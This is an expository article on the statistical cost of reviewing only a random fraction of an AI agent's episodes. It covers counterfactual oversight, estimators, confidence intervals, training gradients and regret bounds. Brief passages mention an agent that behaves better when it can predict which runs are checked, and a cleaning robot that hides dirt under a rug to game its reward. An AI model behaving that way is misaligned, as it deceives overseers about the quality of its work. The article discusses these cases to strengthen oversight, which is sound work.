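# The statistical cost of evaluating only a small random fraction of an AI agent's actions

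## What it means to evaluate only a random fraction of an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands, and writing and testing code. The people who deploy agents want to know whether the work is good, and often they can only find out by having an expert check it carefully. An agent can finish in minutes a task that takes an expert an hour or more to check, and one company can run thousands of copies of the agent at once.

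One option is to check a few of an agent's tasks, chosen at random, and treat the results as evidence about all of them. Auditors and factory inspectors have long worked this way. With AI agents, developers can also use the ratings for training. Checking fewer tasks saves work, but it makes estimates of the agent's performance less precise, slows the agent's learning, and leaves a good chance of missing rare failures.

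### A human behind a biased coin

Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, described an early version of the scheme in *Human in counterfactual loop*. He starts with three commonly discussed options for supervising a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. The machine can run unsupervised, follow a human's instructions, or act by itself while a human watches and steps in when necessary. Christiano adds a fourth option, which places the human in what he calls the counterfactual loop.

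Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example, the coin comes up heads with a probability of 0.001%, or about once in 100,000 flips. On heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision. On tails, it asks nobody. Either way, the system predicts what the human would eventually say if the coin had come up heads, and acts as if the human had already said it. The human's real answer never affects the decision it is about, but it gives the predictor a concrete event to predict and data to learn from.

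Evaluating only a small random fraction of actions lets one person oversee many machines working in parallel. The machines need not wait for an answer, and the person can spend hours on the rare case that comes up. A group could also fill this role, and Christiano mentions a whole democracy as the extreme case. The "overseer" is whichever person, group or trusted process supplies the judgement that counts. The probability of consulting the overseer cannot be zero, for reasons best explained alongside the choice of rate.

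The system now depends heavily on the predictor. Christiano argues that if the predictor is strong, any failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made. If it is weak, he thinks the system will make errors that a human on the spot would have caught, but will not fail through having different preferences from the human. That last claim looks optimistic. A predictor that has learned the wrong lesson from a handful of answers can steadily push the system towards things no overseer wants, and the people affected will care little whether the fault is one of judgement or of preference.

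An overseer can flip the coin and rate the cases it selects without building a predictor, and this alone is valuable.

### Why the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains how evaluating a random fraction of an agent's actions addresses two problems with ordinary supervised learning, where developers train a system on examples labelled with the right answers and then deploy it. The world may change, making the old examples less relevant, or the examples may contain accidental regularities that do not hold in real use. Developers usually respond by continuing to collect labels after deployment and by making the labelled cases as similar as possible to the real ones. Taken to their limit, these remedies make the labelled cases a random subset of the real ones, as in counterfactual oversight. Any real case may become a training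 case, and the selection happens after the system has already dealt with it.

The argument is short enough to write out. Let $x$ be the situation and $y$ what the system does in it. If nothing the system can detect when it produces $y$ carries information about the coin, then the coin is independent of both, and

$$P(x, y \mid \text{heads}) = P(x, y \mid \text{tails}).$$

Evaluated and unevaluated cases come from the same distribution, so any score that depends on the situation and the behaviour has the same expected value in both groups. A system that behaves well on average in the evaluated cases must therefore behave equally well on average in the rest. This holds however the system works internally and however unusual the situations are. A test set prepared in advance does not give this assurance, because real use may differ from it.

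The argument does require that the agent be unable to predict which actions will be evaluated. If reviewers only pick tasks that came in on weekday mornings, or the logging software tags the selected runs before the agent starts, the evaluated and unevaluated tasks can differ, and the agent might have reason to behave better on one group than the other. Making the random selection after the agent has finished prevents most of these problems. Christiano expects the full precaution to be overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He wants a fairly easy solution that would work even in extreme cases. Drawing a random number after the run takes almost no effort, though, so an overseer has little reason to leave it out.

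The equation above holds for a coin of any bias, so it does not guarantee a precise estimate. Over 100,000 decisions, Christiano's 0.001% coin produces one consultation on average, and about 37% of the time it produces none. The two groups still have the same distribution, but the overseer has learned almost nothing about either. Collecting 1,000 ratings at that rate would take about 100 million decisions. That may be feasible for a fleet of machines that make small choices all day and share their data, but it is infeasible for an agent that does a few thousand long jobs a year. Random selection removes the error that comes from evaluating unrepresentative cases, but not the error that comes from evaluating few cases. Most of what follows is about this second error.

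The guarantee is also one about averages. Christiano came back to this in *low stakes alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but continued training on the new cases corrects it, and if each decision matters little then so does the bad patch. He puts this formally. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, $\rho$ the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, and $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given case. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what a well-aligned system would achieve by at most an amount of order

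$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Since this grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per decision shrinks over time. But the bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. An agent that can wipe a company's records in one run has a very large $\rho$, and rating that run a week later does not restore the records. Christiano also notes that such a bound can be derived only for convex losses, a class of well-behaved training problems that excludes neural networks, and he argues by analogy for neural networks.

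### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

The same idea has a counterpart in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then makes behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action given what it has seen so far. An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task, and may consist of hundreds of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that every episode comes with a reward, which works for a video game with a score but not when the reward is an expert's considered opinion.

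In May 2016 Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning in an informal essay. A month later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues including Christiano, adopted the definition and credited the essay. In this setting, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or individual time steps, but its performance counts on all of them. Episodes with a visible reward are called labelled, and the others unlabelled.

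The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. The real objective might be how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours, but nobody will spend those hours on every training run. Quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible, do not perfectly track what the user cares about. A robot could leave no visible dirt by pushing the mess under a rug, which a few detailed inspections would reveal.

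*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* separates two ways of choosing the labelled episodes. In the random setting, episodes are chosen at random, as with Christiano's coin. In the active setting, the agent asks to see the reward on the episodes that would teach it most, with the aim of using few requests and little training time. The paper calls the active setting more interesting, which seems right if the goal is to learn quickly. But the requested labels are no longer a random subset, so the same-distribution argument no longer applies, and their plain average can be a bad estimate of the agent's overall performance. Correcting for the uneven selection requires weights, which are discussed later.

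The paper also gives a baseline for judging any method, which is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. An agent trained this way will generally learn very slowly. As a first experiment, the paper proposes simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether the agent still learns nearly as fast as it does when the reward is visible on every episode.

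Researchers have since tried small fractions on harder problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The feedback consisted of choices between pairs of short clips. Among recent work on language models, *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels, and in *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used true rewards on 20% of the runs. Their labelled and unlabelled questions are random splits of the same datasets, so their work fits the random setting. However, whether a question has a label is fixed from the start, whereas in Christiano's version chance decides after the system has acted. All these methods also use the unlabelled episodes, mostly by predicting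 the missing rewards.

### A running example and its terms

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A company has an agent do 100,000 coding tasks, each taking about an hour. In truth, 90% of the results are acceptable. Running the agent on one task costs \$1, and a careful review of the result by an experienced engineer costs \$100. The company reviews each result with a probability of 1%.

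| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | $N$ | 100,000 |
| Sampling probability | $p$ | 1% |
| Evaluations, on average | $n = pN$ | 1,000 |
| Acceptable episodes | | 90% |
| Cost of running all episodes | | \$100,000 |
| Cost of evaluating the sample | | about \$100,000 |
| Cost of evaluating every episode | | \$10,000,000 |

An evaluation is the overseer's careful rating of one episode, here 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The sampling probability $p$ is the chance that a given episode is evaluated. Because each episode is selected independently, the number of evaluations $n$ varies around 1,000, usually between about 940 and 1,060.

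The mean is the average score. Over all 100,000 episodes it is 0.9, but the company does not know this figure and wants to. The variance measures how much individual scores differ from the mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. Nine in ten scores are 0.1 from the mean and one in ten is 0.9 from it, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The company's estimate is the mean of the scores it has. Another thousand episodes would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth that comes from chance in the sampling. It equals the square root of the variance divided by $n$. For pass-or-fail scores Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, writes it as

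$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of passes in the sample. With 0.9 and 1,000 this comes to 0.0095, so the company's estimate will typically be off by about one percentage point.

The prices are invented, but the ratio between them is plausible. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, includes a cost analysis of 220 tasks. Human experts took 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of \$361. An expert reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, at a cost of \$86. GPT-5's attempts were 474 times cheaper than the experts' work, or about 76 cents each, so reviewing an attempt cost over a hundred times as much as producing it. These figures are for a 2025 model that took a few minutes per task, and an agent that runs for hours may well cost more.

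Reviewing every task limits how much a model can speed up the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reexamines such claims about time saved, points out that in the same data, review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task. Even a model that answered instantly could therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 3.7. In the workflow that *GDPval* models, an expert who finds a bad result redoes the task. Reviewing only 1% of the tasks raises the limit on speed, but bad results among the other 99% go out uncorrected.

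### Measuring, training and catching failures

An overseer could use the thousand evaluations for different purposes, and a number that is plenty for one purpose may be far too small for another.

The least demanding task is measuring how often the agent, as it stands, does acceptable work. With a thousand ratings, we can estimate this to within about one percentage point, which is precise enough for many decisions, such as whether to keep using the agent.

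Training requires more information from the same ratings, because the developers now need to know which behaviour led to the good ones. A single score for an hour of work provides little information about which of several hundred actions were responsible for it. Training also changes the agent, so last month's ratings describe a policy no longer in use, and the developers must keep collecting new ones.

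Catching failures is even harder, because knowing the average doesn't identify individual failures. When *GDPval*'s graders re-examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human expert, they marked roughly 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. As an illustration, if the same share applied to the 10,000 unacceptable episodes in the running example, 300 would be catastrophic, and a 1% sample would contain about three of them. The company would learn that such failures happen, which is useful, but nobody would review the other 297 or so.

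## Estimating how well the agent performs from the evaluated fraction

The company in the running example estimates its agent's performance by averaging about 1,000 ratings. Textbooks usually start from a different estimator, which multiplies each rating by a weight. This estimator also works when some episodes are sampled more often than others, but it can waste most of the reviewing budget if it is used carelessly.

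### Weighting each evaluation by 1/p

If the company evaluates one episode in a hundred, each evaluated episode can stand for a hundred. Let $r_i$ be the rating that episode $i$ would get if someone evaluated it, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the coin selects the episode and 0 if it does not. The estimator multiplies each observed rating by the inverse-probability weight $1/p$, adds up the results and divides by the number of episodes run:

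$$\hat\mu_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i\, r_i}{p}.$$

The subscript stands for Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published the method in 1952. Their estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all the ways the coins could fall equals the true value. This is because $I_i/p$ equals $1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so it averages 1. Each term therefore averages $r_i$, and the whole expression averages the true mean $\mu$. This holds for any $p$ above zero and any distribution of ratings.

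The variance takes one more step. The square of $I_i r_i/p$ is $r_i^2/p^2$ with probability $p$, so on average it is the mean of $r^2$ divided by $p$. The mean of $r^2$ equals $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ratings. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of one term, and averaging $N$ independent terms divides it by $N$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{HT}}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{p}-\mu^2\right].$$

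In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09 and $\mu^2$ is 0.81. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 90, and subtracting 0.81 leaves 89.19. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.030. The plain average of the same ratings has a standard error of 0.0095, less than a third as large.

### Why raw weights are so noisy

The formula can also be written as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{pN}+\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{pN}.$$

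The first term comes from differences between the ratings. The second remains even when all the ratings are the same, as Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) point out in *Worth Weighting?*, a paper on survey experiments. If every task were acceptable, the estimate would be the number of evaluations divided by 1,000, so if the coin happened to select 1,040 tasks, the company would estimate that 104% of the agent's work was acceptable. This second term comes entirely from random variation in the number of evaluations, which the company knows exactly, and it makes up nine-tenths of the variance when the true figure is 90%.

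The standard error also depends on which outcome the engineers record as 1. If they record unacceptable results as 1 and acceptable ones as 0, the mean becomes 0.1 and the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.010, although the reviews are the same.

One remedy is to subtract a baseline. The company picks a rough guess $b$ before it looks at the ratings, weights only the differences from $b$, and adds $b$ back at the end:

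$$\hat\mu_b = b+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i\,(r_i-b)}{p}.$$

This estimator is still unbiased, and its variance has $\mu-b$ in place of $\mu$. If $b$ equals the true mean, the variance is $\sigma^2/(pN)$. A rough guess for $b$ gives nearly as low a variance. With $b=0.8$, the standard error is 0.0100.

The other remedy is to divide by the number of evaluations that took place, instead of the number the company expected. This is the self-normalised estimator, which survey statisticians call the Hájek estimator:

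$$\hat\mu_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i I_i r_i/p}{\sum_i I_i/p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{evaluated}} r_i .$$

When every episode has the same sampling probability, the weights cancel and the estimate is the plain average. Adding a constant to every rating then shifts the estimate by that constant. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about recommender systems, where such a shift changes the behaviour of raw weighting but not of the self-normalised form.

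The two remedies are closely related. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) treats both as control variates, which means that they use a random quantity with a known average to cancel part of the noise in another. Here that quantity is the number of evaluations, which averages $pN$. If we substitute the plain average for $b$ in the baseline formula, the weighted differences sum to zero and we get the plain average back. In large samples this is as good as subtracting the true mean, and *Collaborative Heterogeneous Causal Inference Beyond Meta-analysis* (2024) gives a short proof.

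The plain average therefore has a variance of about $\sigma^2/(pN)$. With raw weights, the company would spend \$100,000 on 1,000 reviews and get about the same precision as a plain average of 100 reviews, which would cost \$10,000.

Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, study a family of estimators that includes both forms. A number $\lambda$ sets how far the denominator moves from the number of episodes run ($\lambda=0$, raw weighting) towards the sum of the weights ($\lambda=1$, the self-normalised form). With equal sampling probabilities, their large-sample variance simplifies to

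$$\frac{1-p}{pN}\left[\sigma^2+(1-\lambda)^2\mu^2\right].$$

The best choice is then $\lambda=1$, the plain average. The gain over raw weighting is large when the mean is large compared with the spread, and almost disappears when the mean is near zero, as it is for the rate of a rare failure. When the probabilities are unequal, the best $\lambda$ can differ from 1, and self-normalising can occasionally do worse than raw weighting.

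The self-normalised estimator is a ratio of two random quantities, which generally makes it slightly biased. Miratrix and colleagues approximate the bias as minus the covariance between ratings and weights, divided by the expected number of evaluations. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the standard error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a large sample the bias is usually the smaller problem. When all the weights are equal, the estimator is the plain average, and the covariance and bias are both zero. Its only defect is then that it is undefined if the coin selects nothing, which practically never happens with 1,000 expected evaluations.

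### The number of evaluations matters, and the fraction hardly does

The standard error of the plain average, about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, does not depend separately on the number of episodes or the sampling probability.

| Episodes run | Sampling probability | Evaluations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 0.00095 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.0095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0095 |
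| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.095 |

Cutting the sampling probability a hundredfold makes the error ten times as large. Reviewing 1% of actions instead of all of them saves the company \$9.9 million and raises the typical error from 0.1 percentage points to about 1. Cutting the rate again, to 0.01%, saves only \$99,000 more and raises the error to nearly 10 points.

A thousand evaluations give almost as precise an estimate for a million episodes as for a hundred thousand, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Larger deployments can therefore reach the same precision by evaluating a smaller fraction of their episodes. A firm whose agent does 2,000 tasks a year would get only 20 evaluations from a 1% sample, with a standard error of almost seven points, and would have to review half its tasks to match the precision in the running example.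 Customers who know only that a vendor checks 1% of its agent's work therefore know very little about how precisely the vendor can estimate the quality of that work.

The fraction itself has an effect if the company only wants to know how well the agent did on these particular 100,000 tasks. Evaluating all of them would then leave no sampling error, which the factor $1-p$ in Khan and Ugander's formula accounts for. At 1% the factor makes almost no difference, reducing the standard error from 0.00949 to 0.00944, while at 50% it reduces the standard error by 29%. But the company probably also cares about next month's tasks. In that case the 100,000 tasks are themselves a sample of the work the agent might do, and even evaluating every one leaves a standard error of 0.00095. The table gives standard errors for this case.

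To plan a sample, the company needs a value for $\sigma$ before it has any ratings. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so the standard error of the average over 1,000 evaluations is at most 0.016.

### Confidence intervals when the sample is small

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With a thousand evaluations, the interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If 900 of the 1,000 tasks pass, it runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. With few scores, the distribution can have a quite different shape, making the interval misleading.

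Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. If an agent passes or fails every task in the sample, the estimated standard error is zero and the usual interval shrinks to a single point, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores many times and measuring how much the average varies, also contained the true value too rarely.

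Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for pass-or-fail scores. One is the Wilson interval. With $\bar r$ for the share of passes and $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\bar r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\bar r(1-\bar r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. With $s$ passes, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. Suppose an agent passes 19 of 20 reviews. The usual interval runs from 85% to 105%, so its upper limit is impossible and its lower limit is too high. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both run from about 76% to 99%. At 900 passes out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%, nearly the same as the usual interval, so using it has no drawback when the sample is large.

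In more recent simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for samples of 15 to 100, using both invented data and subsets of real benchmark results. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For comparing two systems on the same pass-or-fail tasks, he prefers Bonett and Price's adjusted interval to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, because it performed better in the worst cases and ran much faster. He advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, but an overseer with ten reviews will probably learn more from reading them than from an interval.

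Many agent evaluations report scores without formal confidence intervals. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that curate biological databases, lists five influential agent benchmarks that do this, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and attributes the omission to the expense of long runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports intervals for the subset of tasks its budget allowed, and they range from ±0.01 to ±0.14. With an interval of ±0.14, only a large difference between two agents would be detectable.

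Agents also behave differently from run to run, and an interval based on one run of each benchmark task does not measure this variation separately. In *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning space missions, one agent attempted the same five cases three times, and its average scores were 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0 out of 100. Random sampling from live work handles this fairly well, because each evaluated episode is a new task and a new run, so the ratings reflect variation both between tasks and between runs. If the company reviews several attempts at the same task, it should not count them as independent evaluations. *SpatialBench* (2025), which ran each of its 146 biology problems three times, first averages the attempts at each problem and then treats the 146 averages as the sample.

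### What can go wrong

The formulas so far assume that the company gets a correct rating for every selected episode. Suppose instead that engineers finish 95% of the reviews of acceptable work but only 70% of the reviews of unacceptable work, because tangled code takes longer to judge and people put it off. If 900 of 1,000 selected tasks are acceptable, the company receives 855 passes and 70 failures. The plain average is 92.4%, which is 2.4 points too high, and a larger sample would not correct this error. Raw weighting counts each missing review as a zero and gives 85.5%, which is too low.

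This is easy to spot, because the company knows which reviews it ordered and can see that 75 are missing. It can also calculate the range of possible pass rates, from 85.5% if all 75 were failures to 93% if all were passes. The best remedy is to get the missing reviews. If that isn't possible, the company can treat the chance that a review comes back as part of the sampling probability, as Miratrix and colleagues do with survey non-response, but it then has to estimate that chance from what it knows about the tasks.

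Evaluators also need to decide in advance what counts as missing. In the first of the three *AstroAgentBench* runs, one attempt failed before the agent started because the software could not find the model. The benchmark's rules score this failure as zero. Leaving the attempt out would have raised the average from 43.8 to 54.8. It makes sense to count the failure when judging the whole system as customers would experience it, but not when judging the agent's ability.

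Late reviews cause a temporary version of the same bias. If good work passes review in a day and bad work takes three weeks, this week's average will be too high until the slow reviews arrive. The company can wait until every review in a batch is in, or it can average the reviews it has and give more weight to the kinds that are less likely to have arrived by then. *Flexible Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference for Censored Outcomes* (2026) sets out self-normalised weights for a related problem, in which observation stops before some outcomes are known.

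The agent may also change during the sampling period. Suppose the company installs a new model halfway through the month, and the share of acceptable work drops from 94% to 86%. The average for the month is 90%, but this overstates how well the current agent performs. Splitting the reviews by version reveals the change, since an eight-point gap between two groups of 500 reviews is more than four standard errors. A drop from 91% to 89% would be only about one standard error and could easily be missed. At a minimum, the company should record which version produced each episode.

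Errors by the evaluators are harder to see, and with pass-or-fail ratings, careless mistakes usually do not cancel out. If an engineer gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time in either direction, an agent with 90% acceptable work will appear to have 86%, because there are nine times as many good results to mark down as bad ones to mark up. Evaluating all 100,000 episodes would give the same wrong answer with a narrower error bar. The company needs a second, more careful review of a random subset to detect the problem. If that review reveals the error rates, the company can correct for them. In this example, subtracting 0.05 from 0.86 and dividing by 0.90 (1 minus the two error rates) gives 0.90.

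Reviewers also differ in strictness. Say ten engineers each review 100 randomly assigned tasks, and differences in strictness shift their pass rates by about three percentage points up or down. Because these shifts average out over only ten people, they add as much variance to the estimate as the sampling of tasks does. The true standard error is about 0.013, but the usual formula gives 0.0095. The problem can be detected by comparing the engineers' pass rates, which would typically spread by three points from chance alone but spread by just over four when strictness also varies.

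Some developers use a language model instead of human reviewers as the judge. Arawjo found that such a judge can give misleading results even when it agrees closely with people. In his simulations of comparisons between equally good systems, tests on uncorrected judge scores often showed a difference that did not exist. For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, this risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because, when a judge makes few random errors, even a small consistent bias is enough to look like a real difference.

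## Training the agent when most episodes carry no evaluation

To train the agent, developers need to know how to change it as well as how good it is. The usual method is the policy gradient. A language model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, and the gradient of the average reward is the direction in which changing them raises the reward fastest. Developers estimate this gradient from a batch of episodes, move the parameters a small step in that direction, run new episodes with the changed agent, and repeat. When most episodes have no rating, the simplest option is to ignore the unrated ones.

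### A gradient from a few evaluated episodes

Suppose the developers run a batch of $B$ episodes, and the overseer evaluates each with probability $p$. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the overseer evaluates episode $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $r_i$ be the rating, $b$ a baseline such as the average of earlier ratings, and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ takes the actions in episode $i$. The weighted estimate of the gradient is

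$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{Z_i}{p}\,G_i,\qquad G_i=(r_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ points in the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The update moves the agent's parameters in that direction if the rating is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

Like the weighted mean, this estimate is right on average for any $p$ above zero, and its variance follows by the same steps. If $g$ is the true gradient,

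$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\frac{1}{B}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^2}{p}-\lVert g\rVert^2\right].$$

Gradients from single episodes usually point in very different directions, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^2$ is much larger than $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and the last term hardly matters. The variance therefore grows roughly as $1/p$. Evaluating 1% of a batch gives a gradient with about a hundred times the variance of full evaluation.

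Sparse evaluation hurts training because each update has fewer informative episodes. The expected number of evaluated episodes is $pB$, so 10,000 episodes at 1% give about as good an update direction as 100 episodes with full evaluation. When $p$ is the same for every episode, the weight multiplies every term by the same number, which lengthens the step but doesn't change its direction. Developers could drop the weight and raise the step size to match. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, cancels most of the factor anyway because it divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size.

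Small batches also make the size of each training step depend on how many evaluations happen to fall in the batch. With 100 episodes and a 1% rate, 37% of batches contain no evaluation at all. A batch with three typically produces a step about 1.7 times as long as a batch with one (the square root of three, because the gradients from single episodes point in very different directions). It is better to wait for a fixed number of evaluations and average over those. The agent doesn't change during the wait, so all the episodes still come from the current policy.

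If the software records missing ratings as zeros and subtracts a baseline of 0.9 from every episode, the gradient estimate still points in the right direction on average, but 99 of every 100 terms are pure noise. If 90% of the work is acceptable and good and bad episodes have gradient terms of similar size, the variance is almost 900 times what it would be if the software subtracted the baseline from evaluated episodes only. Many developers of language models use the average of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. With eight attempts per task, each evaluated independently with 1% probability, only about 0.3% of tasks have at least two evaluated attempts to compare. Selecting each task with 1% probability and evaluating all eight attempts at the selected tasks avoids this problem at the same reviewing cost.

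So training needs about as many evaluations as before, but $1/p$ times as many episodes to collect them. Suppose an improvement takes 10,000 evaluations, at the running example's prices of \$1 per episode and \$100 per review. Evaluating every episode means running 10,000 episodes, which costs \$1.01 million. Evaluating 1% of episodes means running a million, which costs \$2 million, nearly twice as much for the same agent. If the developers discard the unevaluated episodes, sparse evaluation makes sense only when those episodes would have run anyway, because customers want the work done.

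### Regret with a limited number of evaluations

When customers want the agent's work, the quality of every episode matters, including the ones nobody reviews. The relevant measure is regret, the total reward lost across all episodes compared with always using the best available policy.

Theorists have studied a simplified version in which the learner chooses among $K$ fixed policies for $T$ rounds, one task per round. Each policy's loss on a task is 1 minus the reward it would earn, and lies between 0 and 1. The learner may ask to see the losses in at most $m$ rounds, so $m$ corresponds to the number of evaluations. David Helmbold and Sandra Panizza proposed this setting, called label-efficient prediction, in 1997. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) gives upper and lower bounds of the same order for the best possible regret. The textbook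 *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) contains full proofs.

Their algorithm flips a coin with $p=m/T$ in every round. Each policy starts with a weight of 1, and the learner picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. On heads, the learner sees the loss $\ell_{i,t}$ of every policy $i$ in round $t$ and multiplies that policy's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}/p}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. On tails, the weights stay as they are. The expected regret is then at most

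$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{m}}.$$

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t$, which starts at $K$. Let $\tilde\ell_{i,t}=Z_t\ell_{i,t}/p$ be the weighted loss estimate and $\tilde L_i$ its total over all rounds. Policy $i$ ends with weight $e^{-\eta\tilde L_i}$, and the sum of the weights is at least as large as the largest of them, so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta\min_i\tilde L_i-\ln K.$$

The sum also shrinks in each round according to how badly the learner's own mixture of policies did. Write $\bar\ell_t$ for the average of the estimates under the learner's choice probabilities. Because $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$ for positive $x$, and no estimate exceeds $1/p$,

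$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\;\le\;-\eta\,\bar\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{2p}\,\bar\ell_t.$$

Adding this up over all rounds, combining it with the first inequality and averaging over the coins turns the estimates back into true losses and gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2p}.$$

The $1/p$ in the second term comes from the noise that the weights add. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{2p\ln K/T}$ balances the two terms and gives the bound. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) halves the constant with a slightly sharper argument.

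With feedback in every episode, the best achievable regret over $T$ episodes and $K$ policies is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Evaluating only $m$ of the episodes multiplies it by $\sqrt{T/m}$. With a million episodes, 100 policies and 10,000 evaluations, the regret is about 21,000, leaving out constants, compared with 2,100 with full feedback. If the reward is 1 for acceptable work and 0 otherwise, the company delivers about 21,000 more unacceptable results than it would have with the best policy, which is 2.1% of all its work.

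The regret per episode is of order $\sqrt{\ln K/m}$, which does not depend on $T$, so the number of evaluations matters more than the fraction, as it did for measurement. But total regret still grows with the number of episodes. Spreading the same 10,000 evaluations over ten million episodes leaves the regret per episode at 2.1% and raises the total to about 210,000.

### Why no method can do much better

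Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that every method has a regret of at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt m$ on some problem with two policies. In the problem they construct, one policy succeeds slightly more than half the time and the other slightly less, by a margin of $1/(4\sqrt m)$ on each side. With 10,000 evaluations, the success rates are 50.25% and 49.75%. The gap is half a percentage point, which is also the standard error of a success rate measured on 10,000 tasks, so no method can reliably tell the policies apart. A learner loses half a percentage point of expected success each time it picks the wrong one, and these losses add up over the agent's episodes to give the lower bound.

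For more policies, the lower bound grows as $T\sqrt{\log_2 K/m}$. The upper bound depends on $T$, $K$ and $m$ in the same way but is larger. With 128 policies, a million episodes and 10,000 evaluations, the lower bound is about 1,000 and Audibert and Bubeck's upper bound is about 15,600. An overseer can rely on these formulas for how regret changes with the number of evaluations (it halves when they quadruple), but not for the regret itself.

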